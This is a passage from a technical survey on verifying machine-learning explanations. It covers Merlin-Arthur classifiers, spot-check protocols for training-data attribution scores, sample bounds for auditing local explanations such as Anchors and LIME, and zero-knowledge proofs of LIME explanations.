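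Another test, on the digits 1 to 5, measured how much of the information came from Merlin's choice of pixels rather than from the pixels themselves. Without Morgana, Arthur made few errors even when the selected pixels contained little information about the digit, so Merlin must have been encoding the digit in his choice of pixels. With Morgana, and a soundness error below 0.05, the information from his choice fell to zero, and Arthur made more errors on small masks because he could no longer rely on the code.

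### How hard it is to exploit the correlation

A large κ does harm only if Merlin and Arthur find a way to exploit it. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, supposes that they do so deliberately, making Merlin's evidence as uninformative as possible while keeping both errors below the auditor's limits. He proves that this problem is NP-hard.

The proof uses a known hard problem, which is to choose k points in a graph so that as many lines as possible run between them. It turns the graph into a dataset as follows:

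1. Each point becomes an input outside the class.
2. Each line becomes two inputs inside the class, which share two features.
3. One of these features occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1.
4. The other also occurs in the two outside inputs that stand for the ends of the line, so its precision is 0.5.

The soundness limit lets Morgana succeed on at most k of the outside inputs. Merlin wants to use as many uninformative features as he can, so he needs k points with as many lines between them as possible. Anyone who could always find the most deceptive strategy could therefore solve the graph problem.

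Even approximating the greatest possible loss of precision is hard. Under a further conjecture about finding dense parts of random graphs, no efficient method always gets within a factor of roughly m^(1/8) of it, where m is the number of features. Ignoring constants, this factor is 10 for a hundred million features. If the best deception lowered precision from 1 to 0.5, one ten times weaker would lower it only to 0.95.

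But this result concerns the worst case. It shows that no efficient method succeeds on every dataset, while a bank needs a method that succeeds only on its own. Wäldchen points out that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet trained networks do it well. The factor m^(1/8) is also small compared with the gap it would have to close, since the greatest possible loss of precision can be about m times the loss that the measured errors suggest.

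Wäldchen still concludes that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative. The fish and fruit dataset is a counterexample, because its deceptive strategy is easy to find. Wäldchen also argues that a deceptive strategy has to be learned from training data and then work on new inputs. That should rule out codes made of arbitrary pixels, but not a strategy that uses fish and fruit, because a network that has learned to tell them apart can do so in new pictures too.

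### Attempts to do without the correlation term

In 2026 Turan and colleagues wrote that κ and α "cannot in general be estimated from data". They present the theorem as the motivation for their method and don't calculate a guaranteed precision for their own classifiers. In their largest experiments, Merlin almost never selects the same set of concepts twice, so they can't measure precision directly either.

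They also have many classes, while the theorem covers only two, so they apply it to each class against all the others. With a thousand equally common classes, a feature unrelated to the class already has an average precision of 0.998, because two random inputs nearly always both belong to the other classes. A guarantee of 0.94 would be worthless here, since the bound has to exceed 0.999 to show that the evidence carries any information.

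Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, adapt the method to language models that answer questions from documents. Parcalabescu, a co-author, explains how they calculate a minimum amount of information from the two error rates alone. They score each answer as right or wrong, combine the error rates into one and subtract its entropy from 1 bit. A combined error rate of 5 per cent has an entropy of 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits. They also define soundness more strictly, requiring Arthur to abstain when Morgana has removed the evidence. Otherwise, a model that remembered the answer from its training would be scored as if it had used the document.

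This minimum describes how much Arthur's answers depend on what he is shown. It is useful to know about a language model, but it doesn't replace κ. With a thousand fish and a thousand fruits, both error rates are close to zero, so the calculation would give nearly 1 bit, even though no single fish or fruit indicates the class.

### Why Arthur has to judge each piece of evidence alone

In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur sees evidence from one prover at a time. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two opposing sides present their cases before the judge decides. Wäldchen and colleagues show that a judge who sees both provers' evidence at once can be right every time even when each piece of evidence is uninformative on its own, so debate is a weaker test of the evidence than it may seem.

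A dataset of four two-letter inputs is enough to show the idea. AB and CD belong to class 1, and BC and DA belong to class 2. Each letter occurs once in each class, so every letter has a precision of 0.5. Merlin always sends the first letter of the input, and Arthur knows this.

Suppose the input is AB, so Merlin sends A. If Morgana sends B, Arthur has both letters, and AB is the only input that contains both. If she sends A or nothing, Arthur has only an A, which he knows Merlin sent, so the input must begin with A. He therefore answers "class 1" whatever Morgana sends, and the same reasoning works for the other three inputs.

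(Wäldchen and colleagues' own example uses pairs of numbers arranged in a line rather than a ring. As printed, the features at the two ends occur in only one class, so they are informative after all.)

When Arthur judges each letter alone, he can't tell whether an A came from Merlin, who saw AB, or from Morgana, who saw DA. A debate can still reach the right answer, but without further conditions on the data or on how the judge decides, its accuracy doesn't show that either side's evidence is informative.

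## Verifying attribution scores with secret spot checks

A Merlin-Arthur classifier explains a decision by showing part of the input. A bank could instead cite its training data, saying that the model refused an applicant because it had learned from 40 earlier borrowers with similar records, most of whom defaulted. Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for its contribution to a decision. The most direct way to get the scores is to retrain the model on part of the data and see how its output changes. This takes so many training runs that hardly anyone who receives the scores could repeat the calculation.

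### Attribution by retraining

Leaving out one example at a time works poorly, because two training runs on the same data already differ by chance, and the difference can hide the effect of a single example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, leave out many examples at once:

1. Draw a random half of the training examples.
2. Train a new model on them from scratch.
3. Run the new model on the input in question and record its margin, which is its raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class.
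4. Repeat many times. Then fit one score per training example, so that a constant plus the scores of the examples in a subset comes close to the margin recorded for that subset.

They applied this to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, and trained 300,000 models, each on half of the photographs. Each model took 17 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), or about 59 days for all of them. Including subsets of other sizes, they trained 3.15 million models. The same models can be used for every photograph because each model can classify them all.

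The scores predicted the average margins of newly trained models with a correlation above 0.99. They also showed how much some predictions depend on a few examples. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training photographs made new models get the answer wrong.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Value*, describe data marketplaces that use such scores to divide a buyer's payment among the people who supplied the data. The operator usually calculates the scores alone, from private data that the suppliers cannot see.

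### Halving every score

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Neel and Pawelczyk, 2025) gives the example of a company that pays for data according to its attribution scores and halves every score to save money. A verifier could train new models on random subsets of the data and test how well the scores predict the models' outputs, but halved scores can do well on this test.

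Suppose a model's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and over random training subsets it has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.05. The best possible scores account for 0.04 of the variance and leave a mean squared error of 0.01. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that any other scores add to this error the sum of their squared deviations from the best scores, suitably scaled. Halving the best scores changes each by half its size, which adds a quarter of 0.04, or 0.01, and raises the error to 0.02.

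The verifier can measure the 0.02 but can't tell whether it is good, because for another applicant, whose result depends on combinations of training examples, 0.02 might be the best any scores could achieve. Correlation is even less help because it ignores scale. Halved scores correlate with the true outputs exactly as well as the originals.

The company's claim therefore has to be that no other scores would have an error lower by more than some tolerance ε.

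### PAC verification

Classifiers raise the same problem. If a company sells a classifier that gets 15 per cent of cases wrong, this may be excellent or very poor, depending on what the best classifier of its kind could do. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, devised PAC verification to settle such claims. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Applied to scores, it sets two conditions:

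- Completeness: if the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier accepts scores whose error is within ε of the lowest possible.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts scores whose error is more than ε above the lowest possible with probability at most δ.

The verifier must also do less work than the prover. Karchmer and colleagues require the number of models the verifier trains to be independent of the dataset's size.

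A proof that the company ran a certain calculation would not meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a marketplace operator show, without revealing the data, that it applied a stated formula. But as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a company can run a calculation correctly on skewed data, and even a correct calculation on good data can give a poor result, so PAC verification tests the result.

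Checking can take nearly as many samples as learning from scratch, as it does for one family of classifiers that Goldwasser and colleagues construct. The hard part is usually finding out how low the error could have been. Saunshi and colleagues had already found a way to do this for attribution scores.

### Finding the lowest possible error without the best scores

Part of a model's output depends on individual training examples, and part depends on combinations of them, such as two examples that matter only together. Additive scores can capture only the individual effects, so their lowest possible error is the part of the mean squared output that comes from combinations.

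To separate the two, Saunshi and colleagues train pairs of models on overlapping subsets. For each training example, the second subset copies the first subset's choice to include or exclude it with probability ρ, and otherwise chooses afresh. An effect that needs k examples carries over to the second model only if the second subset copies all k choices, which happens with probability ρᵏ. The average product of the two outputs is therefore

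B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …,

where B₀ is the square of the average output, B₁ comes from individual examples, B₂ from pairs of examples, and so on. In the example above, B₀ is 0 and B₁ is 0.04. If all the combinations are pairs, B₂ is 0.01.

| Copying probability ρ | Average product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0041 |
| 0.2 | 0.0084 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

A quadratic curve through the first three points gives B₀ = 0 and B₁ = 0.04. Subtracting these from 0.05 gives the lowest possible error, 0.01, without the need to calculate any scores.

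A small ρ is needed to keep larger combinations from distorting the curve, but it also makes individual effects hard to measure. In the table, they have to be estimated from a rise of 0.0041, and dividing by a small ρ magnifies any sampling error. The best compromise is a ρ of about √ε, which requires on the order of 1/ε³ models. This number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, whereas the number of models needed to fit the scores can grow in proportion to it.

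A verifier could train all these models itself, without interacting with the company. Karchmer and colleagues use interaction to pass most of the work to the prover.

### The protocol

1. The verifier draws pairs of overlapping training subsets, of order 1/ε³ in all, and picks a random seed for each subset. The seed fixes every random choice made in training.
2. It secretly marks a random selection of the subsets, of order 1/ε², for recomputation.
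3. It sends the prover all the subsets and seeds, but not the marks.
4. The prover trains a model on each subset and sends back all the models, together with its attribution scores.
5. The verifier trains the marked models itself. If any of them differs from the prover's version, it rejects.
6. From the prover's models, the verifier estimates the lowest possible error.
7. The verifier draws new subsets, again of order 1/ε², trains its own models on them and measures the error of the prover's scores.
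8. It accepts if the measured error is at most ε/2 above the estimated lowest error.

The prover and verifier exchange only two messages. The verifier chooses the seeds, so each subset has one correct reply, and the prover can't train several models and send the most convenient one.

The subsets in step 7 must also stay secret. The prover sends its scores after seeing the first batch of subsets, and with 50,000 scores to adjust, it could fit a few thousand known outputs perfectly and still predict others badly. (A summary in the paper reuses the prover's models for this step, but the full algorithm has the verifier train new ones.)

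Implementations of the protocol should let the prover send a constant as well as the scores. The printed algorithm leaves out the constant, so with half-size subsets an honest prover could fail whenever the average output is not close to zero.

### Many lies and few lies

A company with halved scores can get them accepted only by sending false models that make the estimated lowest error too high, because it can't influence the error measured in step 7.

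If the prover often gives false replies, the spot checks will probably catch at least one. If 2 per cent of the replies are false, 150 checks miss them all with probability 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, however many replies there are.

But 150 checks may be far too few, because even rare lies can change the result. If ε = 0.01, the halved scores have an error of 0.02, so the company needs the estimate of the lowest error to rise from 0.01 to 0.015. Fitting the curve multiplies any change in the average for ρ = 0.1 by 20, so lowering that average by 0.00025 is enough. The company can do this by sending models with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 for one in every thousand of those pairs. If the three values of ρ are equally common, only one reply in 3,000 is false. A verifier who makes 150 checks will miss all the lies 95 per cent of the time, and needs about 9,000 checks to reduce that to 5 per cent.

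The proof divides provers in the same way. Karchmer and colleagues set the threshold at order 1/ε lies, or a fraction of about ε² of the replies.

- Above the line, the spot checks miss every lie with probability at most δ/4.
- Below the line, the lies may escape, but they change each average by an amount of order ε² at most. Dividing by ρ, which is about √ε, magnifies this to order ε^1.5, which is still small compared with ε. The estimated lowest error is therefore nearly right, and bad scores fail the comparison in step 8.

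The two error estimates can each go wrong by chance with probability at most δ/4, so the total soundness error is at most 3δ/4.

| | Models the verifier trains | Models the prover trains for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier works alone | order 1/ε³ | none |
| With interaction | order 1/ε² | order 1/ε³ |

Neither figure for the verifier depends on the size of the dataset. (Some copies of the abstract give the verifier's cost as order 1/ε, but the theorem proves 1/ε².)

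The same trained models can check attribution scores for many decisions at once. By the union bound, checking 1,000 applicants instead of one takes only about 3.3 times as many models at δ = 0.05.

### The cost in practice

Karchmer and colleagues prove their theorem but run no experiments, and the constants that "order" leaves out can be large. For step 7, the standard bound they use requires about 41/ε² models when squared errors lie between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.05. At ε = 0.01 that is over 400,000 models, more than Ilyas and colleagues trained on half-size subsets to get scores for every photograph. Raising ε to 0.1 would require fewer models, but the verifier would then accept the halved scores in the example, because halving adds only 0.01 to the error.

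The bound allows for the worst case, though. If the prediction errors roughly follow a normal distribution, about 800 models are enough for step 7. Together with 9,000 spot checks, that makes about 10,000 training runs, which take two days on one GPU at 17 seconds per run.

The prover, however, would have to train roughly nine million models to estimate the lowest error accurately enough in the example with ρ = 0.1. That would take five years on the same GPU, compared with the two months it took to calculate the scores. The prover's extra work doesn't grow with the dataset, so it becomes a small part of the total for a large enough dataset, but CIFAR-10 is far too small for that.

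Rougher estimates take much less computation. Saunshi and colleagues trained 36,000 models to estimate the lowest error for 1,000 test photographs. Their estimates still depended somewhat on ρ, and two values of ρ gave results with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

The proof of completeness assumes that an honest prover sends the best possible scores, but real scores come from a limited number of training runs and are always slightly off. The verifier can allow for this by halving the error of both its estimates and accepting scores up to 3ε/4 above the estimated minimum. An honest prover's scores then pass if their true error is within ε/2 of the minimum, but the verifier needs four times as many models for step 7, and the prover needs eight times as many for the pairs.

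### When training does not repeat exactly

The spot checks assume that the same data and seed always produce the same model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that models trained on different types of GPU can end up with different weights even if the seed and the order of the data are the same. An honest prover whose hardware differs from the verifier's could therefore fail every check.

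Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs or final losses within a tolerance instead. But a tolerance permits small lies in every reply, and their proof covers only a few lies, of any size. In the example, the company sees both models in each pair, so it can shift each output slightly in whichever direction lowers the product. Shifts of less than 0.001 in the pairs with ρ = 0.1 are enough to get the halved scores accepted. If the verifier tolerates differences of 0.001, spot checks will never reveal these shifts. It is safest for both sides to use the same hardware and software, set up to give identical results.

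The verifier also needs the training data and the full training recipe. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that how far outsiders can attribute a model's predictions to its training data depends on how much the developer discloses. A bank can't hand its customers' records to a rejected applicant, so the verifier will usually have to be a regulator or an auditor.

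### When the best scores are poor

Scores that pass the check are nearly as good as any additive scores can be, but they may still predict the classifier's output poorly. Saunshi and colleagues found that for almost half of their 1,000 photographs, the lowest possible error was under a tenth of the mean squared output. The fit was much worse for photographs near the boundary between two classes. This suggests that the scores are least reliable for close decisions, which are the ones a refused applicant is most likely to contest.

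However, their measure exaggerates the contrast because the mean squared output includes the square of the average output. In the example, the lowest error of 0.01 is 20 per cent of the mean squared output of 0.05. If the output averaged 1 instead of 0 with the same variance, the same error would be about 1 per cent. Confident predictions therefore do well on this measure even when the attribution scores explain their variation no better. The verifier should report the estimated lowest error with its verdict and compare that error with the variance of the output.

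Additive scores can also miss the effect of a group of records. Suppose a model rejects an applicant if its training data includes more than 50 of 100 nearly identical records. Random subsets with three-quarters of the data almost always contain more than 50 of them, so removing any one record almost never changes the decision, and each gets a score close to zero. Removing all 100 would reverse the decision. Saunshi and colleagues show that the group's effect in such a case can be exponentially larger than the sum of the individual effects. They also show that the problem can disappear if the scores predict a margin, which keeps growing as the model becomes more confident, instead of a probability, which levels off near 1.

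Correct scores don't guarantee fair payments. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) shows that a supplier can sometimes earn more by splitting its data among several false names, and the spot checks don't prevent this.

### Scores for the parts of a model

Ilyas and colleagues stress that their scores describe all the models a training procedure might produce, not one particular model. An applicant who was refused wants to know about the model used in her case. Component attribution comes closer to explaining that model because it keeps the trained model fixed and scores its internal parts.

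In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) switch off randomly chosen parts of the model by setting their weights to zero, run the model on the input and record the margin. They repeat this many times, without retraining the model, and then fit one score per part, just as for training examples. Their smallest network had 2,306 parts, each a filter that detects some pattern in an image, and they ran it 50,000 times per image with a tenth of the filters off. The largest had 82,944 parts and needed 200,000 runs per image.

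The theorem of Karchmer and colleagues applies to any additive scores for on-off choices, so the same protocol works here. The verifier sends the prover lists of parts to switch off, the prover returns the model's outputs, and the verifier repeats a secret selection of the runs. Repeating these runs is much easier than repeating training because a fixed model gives the same output each time, apart from small rounding differences.

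For a single decision, though, the protocol may not be worth using. The verifier needs the model's weights for spot checks, and with those it could do all 50,000 runs itself. Checking scores to within 0.01 could easily take more runs than that. The verifier also can't spread the work over many applicants, as it can with retrained models, because it has to run the altered model separately on each applicant's data. The protocol becomes useful when the model is so large that each run takes a lot of compute, or has so many parts that fitting the scores takes far more runs than checking them.

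Shah and colleagues judged their scores by correlation, so scores half as large would have done equally well. They also warn that switching off a part sends the remaining parts signals unlike those they receive in normal use, so it is not the same as removing the part. The scores predict how the model responds to this particular interference, so a bank that offers them as an explanation should state in its claim how it switched parts off, how many it switched off at a time and which output it measured.

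## Checking local explanations by sampling, and when no number of samples is practical

The debt rule in the loan example covered 1,000 applicants, so a verifier could draw 100 files and count the exceptions. Many explanation tools instead give each applicant a separate rule, which applies only to people with similar records. If few such people exist, the verifier has few or no cases to test it on. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how much data such a check needs.

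### The audit model

In their model, a company keeps its classifier secret. The verifier could be a regulator, or a group of applicants who pool the letters they received. It has three things:

- a random sample of inputs from the population
- the classifier's output for each input
- a local explanation for each input, made up of a region around the input and a simple rule that predicts the output for anything in the region

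The verifier can't submit inputs of its own. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this restriction because companies tend to disclose as little as they can.

One applicant's region might be "income between €28,000 and €32,000 and debt ratio between 0.55 and 0.65", with the rule "refuse". Three quantities then describe the company's explanations:

- The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region for which the rule is wrong. If the model approves 5 per cent of the people in this region, the local loss is 0.05.
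- The explainability loss is the share of all inputs whose explanations have a local loss of γ or more, where the verifier chooses γ.
- The locality is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

The verifier would learn less from the average local loss than from the explainability loss. An average of 0.05 could mean that every rule fails for one person in twenty, or that one rule in twenty fails for nearly everybody it covers.

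A region that contains only the applicant always has zero local loss, but the explanation amounts to "because it is you". At the other extreme, a rule for the whole population would have to reproduce the entire model.

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, fits this description exactly. It gives a range for each feature, as in the example above, and its rule is that everyone inside those ranges gets the same decision. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. They imply a linear rule that holds in a small ball around the input, usually without a stated radius. LIME's weighted formula is similar. Shapley values, which SHAP calculates, do not fit because they come with no region and no rule for other inputs, so no other applicant's decision can contradict them.

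### How many inputs the verifier needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's verifier splits its data into two groups. It takes the explanations from the first group and tests each on the members of the second group who fall in its region. It then reports the share of tested explanations with a measured local loss above γ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of inputs it needs is at most of order

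1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²).

Here λ is the locality and ε₂ is the permitted error in the reported share. The verifier may also misjudge explanations whose local loss is within a fraction ε₁ of γ. The first term is the number of explanations to test. The second is the number of test cases each region needs, about 1/(γε₁)², multiplied by the 1/λ draws needed on average to hit the smallest region once.

The procedure skips any explanation whose region contains too few test cases. If there is too little data, a dishonest company could therefore protect false explanations by giving them tiny regions. A careful verifier would set a minimum region size in advance and count smaller regions as failures.

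No other procedure can do much better in general. For every verifier, there is a classifier and a set of explanations with locality λ on which it fails at least a third of the time if it has no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

inputs, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. This holds even if every explanation has the simple form that Anchors uses. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, γ to be below 1/3 and λ to be below ε₂². The data must also vary continuously in at least one feature around every point, as a measurement such as body weight does.

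The proof has to rule out a clever shortcut. Even if the verifier sees only two or three people in each region, it might combine these weak tests across thousands of regions. To see why this can fail, suppose that the population divides into a million equal regions, and compare two companies whose rules have these local losses, each in a quarter of the regions:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
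| Company 2 | 0.037 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.163 |

With γ at 0.09, the explainability loss is 0.5 for the first company and 0.75 for the second. But apart from rounding, the two rows have the same average, average square and average cube. The chance that a rule fails for all three people in a region is the average cube, and the chances of the other possible results also depend only on these three averages. A verifier that samples at most three people from any one region therefore gets no information about which company it is checking, however many regions it combines.

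Regions with four people start to appear after about 70,000 random draws, far fewer than a million, because the four can fall in any region. This is why the exponent of λ in the lower bound is slightly below 1. For smaller tolerances, the proof uses longer rows that agree on more averages, so the verifier needs more people per region and the exponent gets closer to 1.

### A region that holds one person in a million

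Suppose each explanation's region holds one applicant in a million. If the verifier has the records of 10,000 applicants, about 99 per cent of the explanations have no other applicant in their region. The verifier needs 3 million applicants for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one test case for a given explanation. The loan audit used 100 test cases to distinguish an exception rate of 2 per cent from one of 10 per cent. To find that many here, the verifier needs about 100 million applicants, which is more than the population of Germany.

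The theorems only loosely bound the number of applicants an audit needs in this case. With tolerances of 0.01 and the constants from the proof, the lower bound only rules out audits with fewer than about 13,000 applicants. The upper bound, with γ = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, is about 180 trillion. Most of that comes from having to distinguish a local loss of 9.9 per cent from one of 10.1 per cent, but the same formula still gives about 50 billion for distinguishing 5 per cent from 15 per cent.

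The average local loss is much easier to estimate. With 10,000 applicants, a group can test one person's rule on another person in about 100 million ways. About 100 of these tests will involve somebody in the region where the rule applies, which is enough for a rough estimate of the average, weighted towards the larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem does not rule out this cruder check, although they conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. A group could use the check to expose a company whose explanations are mostly invented.

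*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result for Anchors-type explanations. It treats inputs as points in a graph and relates the difficulty to the graph's independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. When regions are tiny, a huge number of inputs can all lie outside one another's regions, and none of them helps check the others.

### Why regions shrink as features are added

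Real explanations may or may not have such small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue mainly from an example with three nested spheres in a space with d dimensions, one per feature. The classifier outputs "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. An explanation of a point on the outer sphere is a ball containing the point, together with a linear rule that divides the ball with a flat boundary.

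A large ball contains curved pieces of all three spheres, which a flat boundary cannot separate. A small ball contains very little of the data, because a ball's share of a sphere falls exponentially as dimensions are added. By the theorem, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or the region holds at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. This limit drops below one in a million at 14 features and is about one in 31 billion at 23.

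The printed proof contains a mistake that affects these figures. It uses 3^(1−d) as an upper bound on the fraction of a sphere covered by a cap extending 60 degrees from its centre, but on an ordinary sphere, where d is 3, the cap covers a quarter of the surface, not a ninth. With the correct size, the argument still gives an exponential decline, but the limit drops below one in a million only at about 80 features. The faster rate may still be right, because the spheres are so close together that a flat boundary should fail in much smaller balls too.

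That closeness also makes the example artificial. With 14 features, the outer sphere is only about one part in 700,000 larger than the middle one, and few real classifiers need to make such fine distinctions. For photographs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that researchers judge a gradient explanation by whether the highlighted pixels look sensible in one picture, and that nobody would expect the linear rule it implies to work on many other natural pictures. This is plausible, but they do not measure locality on any real dataset.

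They are more optimistic about tables with few features. Anchors looks for the largest regions it can find in such tables, and the census rules that Dasgupta and colleagues examined each covered enough people for a sample. Locality is the size of the smallest region, so a single unusual applicant can make it tiny even when nearly all the other regions are large. A verifier that can leave a few explanations unchecked should look at the whole range of region sizes.

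### Choosing inputs inside the region

The lower bound applies only to a verifier that receives random inputs. A verifier that can choose inputs and see the model's true outputs can test a region directly. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes such a check for Anchors, in which the verifier draws n inputs from inside the region and compares the share that get the stated decision with the share the company reported. The measured share is off by Δ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Δ²n), so 185 inputs are enough to get within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the region's size.

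The difficulty is finding inputs in the region. If the verifier uses real people's records, it still has to search about a million to find one in the region. But it needs no decisions or explanations for the records outside the region, so an organisation that already holds 100 million credit records could supply about 100 test cases.

The verifier could instead invent applicants whose details fall in the region, but a company can build a model that treats invented applicants differently, as the attack on LIME and SHAP did. Even a model not built this way may give different results on unnatural inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that Anchors tests image regions by laying part of one picture over others, which produces unrealistic pictures. A rule could hold for these composites and fail for the few real photographs in the region, or the reverse.

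A better generator of artificial data helps only to a limited extent. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) note in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that generators can misrepresent a population where data is sparse, and that checks on small groups are especially sensitive to this. If a region holds one person in a million, a generator can get everything inside it wrong while matching the rest of the population perfectly. Its overall error would be at most one in a million, which is too small for any ordinary test to detect.

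### When explanations save the verifier work

*XAudit* is mainly about using explanations that the verifier already trusts. Its verifier checks whether a model's decisions depend on a particular feature, such as sex. Without explanations, it can swap that feature in randomly chosen records, as in the test of the German credit networks. Finding a changed decision with probability 1 − δ takes about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs of records, where ε is the share of swaps that change the decision.

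| Model | Explanation | Queries needed, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Any | none | order (1/ε) ln(1/δ) |
| Linear, with d features | nearest input that gets the opposite decision | 1 |
| Linear, with d features | Anchors | order d log(2c/ε), with c a constant |
| Decision tree with V nodes | the path taken through the tree | order V |

The second row is so low because a linear model has a flat boundary between "approve" and "refuse", and the shortest path across it is perpendicular. If the nearest approved applicant differs from the refused one in income and debt but not in sex, the model gives sex no weight, so one honest answer is enough to show whether the model uses sex.

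Anchors can be useless in the worst case, because a truthful region may contain only inputs that reveal nothing new about the boundary. But in an experiment on census data, typical regions more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model to a given accuracy. Decision trees also did much better than the worst case. On a credit dataset, a tree with 1,030 nodes took an average of 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing.

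These savings can vanish if the company might lie. Checking one Anchors region to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² inputs, while random testing without any explanations finds a dependence of size Δ with on the order of 1/Δ pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise a verifier who expects the company to lie to ignore the explanations.

### More rounds cannot replace the samples

In the graph protocol, a verifier with little computing power could check a claim by questioning a powerful prover. Couteau and colleagues prove that a bank can't similarly make up for a verifier's lack of data when the claim belongs to a broad class of claims about averages, such as "the model refuses 50 per cent of applicants".

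Suppose the claim counts as true if the real rate is within 1 percentage point of 50 and false if it is more than 2 points away. The gap g is then 0.01. Compare an honest bank whose rate is 51 per cent with a dishonest one whose rate is 53. The dishonest bank can invent a population with a rate of 51 per cent and answer every question exactly as the honest bank would. Its messages then give the verifier no way to tell the two apart, and only the verifier's own random applicants can do so. The number it needs is at least

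α(1 − α)(1 − 4δ)² / (2g²),

where 2δ is the permitted probability of error and both rates lie between α and 1 − α. For a 5 per cent error, that comes to about 1,000 applicants. The bound holds for any number of rounds and any amount of communication, and even if the verifier can run the model as often as it likes.

The bound is weak for rates close to 0 or 1. To check a claim that the model never makes a certain kind of decision, a verifier needs only about 3/g random inputs for a 5 per cent chance of error.

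Couteau and colleagues' theorem is about whole populations, but the same argument works for one local explanation. The dishonest bank invents only the people inside the region, so applicants outside it don't help the verifier detect the deception. If the region holds a share λ of the population, the bound is 1/λ times as large. When λ is one in a million, the bound of 1,000 applicants rises to a billion.

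A prover can still reduce the number of inputs the verifier has to evaluate. In Couteau and colleagues' protocol, the verifier collects order 1/g² inputs but evaluates only order 1/g of them itself, leaving the rest to the prover and spot-checking the answers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes the same division for an earlier method of estimating a model's error, in which the prover receives many unlabelled inputs and the verifier keeps a smaller labelled set hidden. This division saves the verifier a lot of work if each evaluation needs an expert's judgement. If a public generator supplies artificial inputs, the verifier also needs to sample only order 1/g of them, but the result then describes the generator's population.

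### Proving that the bank calculated the explanation correctly

An applicant has only one decision and one explanation, so she can't run any of these audits. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers her a cryptographic check instead. It prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from trying different LIME settings until one gives an explanation that looks harmless.

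The system relies on a commitment, a short string that the bank computes from its model's weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the bank cannot later find different weights that match it. The network's structure is public. The check then works like this:

1. The bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own.
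3. The bank combines the two numbers and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies of her data. Neither side can steer the copies, because each chose its number without knowing the other's.
4. The bank runs the model on the copies and fits LIME's formula to the outputs.
5. The bank sends the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out steps 3 and 4 correctly with the committed weights.
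6. The applicant's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The bank supplies a provable lower bound on the fitting error, and the proof shows that the error of the bank's formula is within a small tolerance of that bound. The proof therefore does not have to repeat the fitting.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested the system on census and credit records with 300 altered copies per explanation. They also tried BorderLIME, a variant that first searches for a nearby input with the opposite decision and then explains the model there. These are the results for neural networks, with the version of LIME they recommend:

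| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Across all the versions of standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. An applicant could easily check such a proof on a phone. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand weights in total, and the server had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. Proofs for larger models will take longer, because the bank has to prove the model's output for every altered copy.

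A valid proof establishes that LIME gives these numbers for this model and this applicant, but not that the numbers describe the model well. LIME returns the best simple formula it can find, which may still be a poor description if the model's decisions follow a complicated pattern near the applicant. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, observe that theoretical guarantees for local explanation methods exist only for simple decision functions. If the applicant is far from the boundary, all the altered copies may get the same decision, and the formula then doesn't show what would change that decision. BorderLIME avoids this problem, but it describes the model around somebody other than the applicant.

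The proof doesn't protect the applicant from a model designed to mislead LIME either. A bank could commit to a scaffolded classifier like the ones that fooled LIME and SHAP. It would use the same weights throughout and follow every step correctly, so the applicant would receive a valid proof of a misleading explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent manipulation of the model itself, and suggest that the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model.

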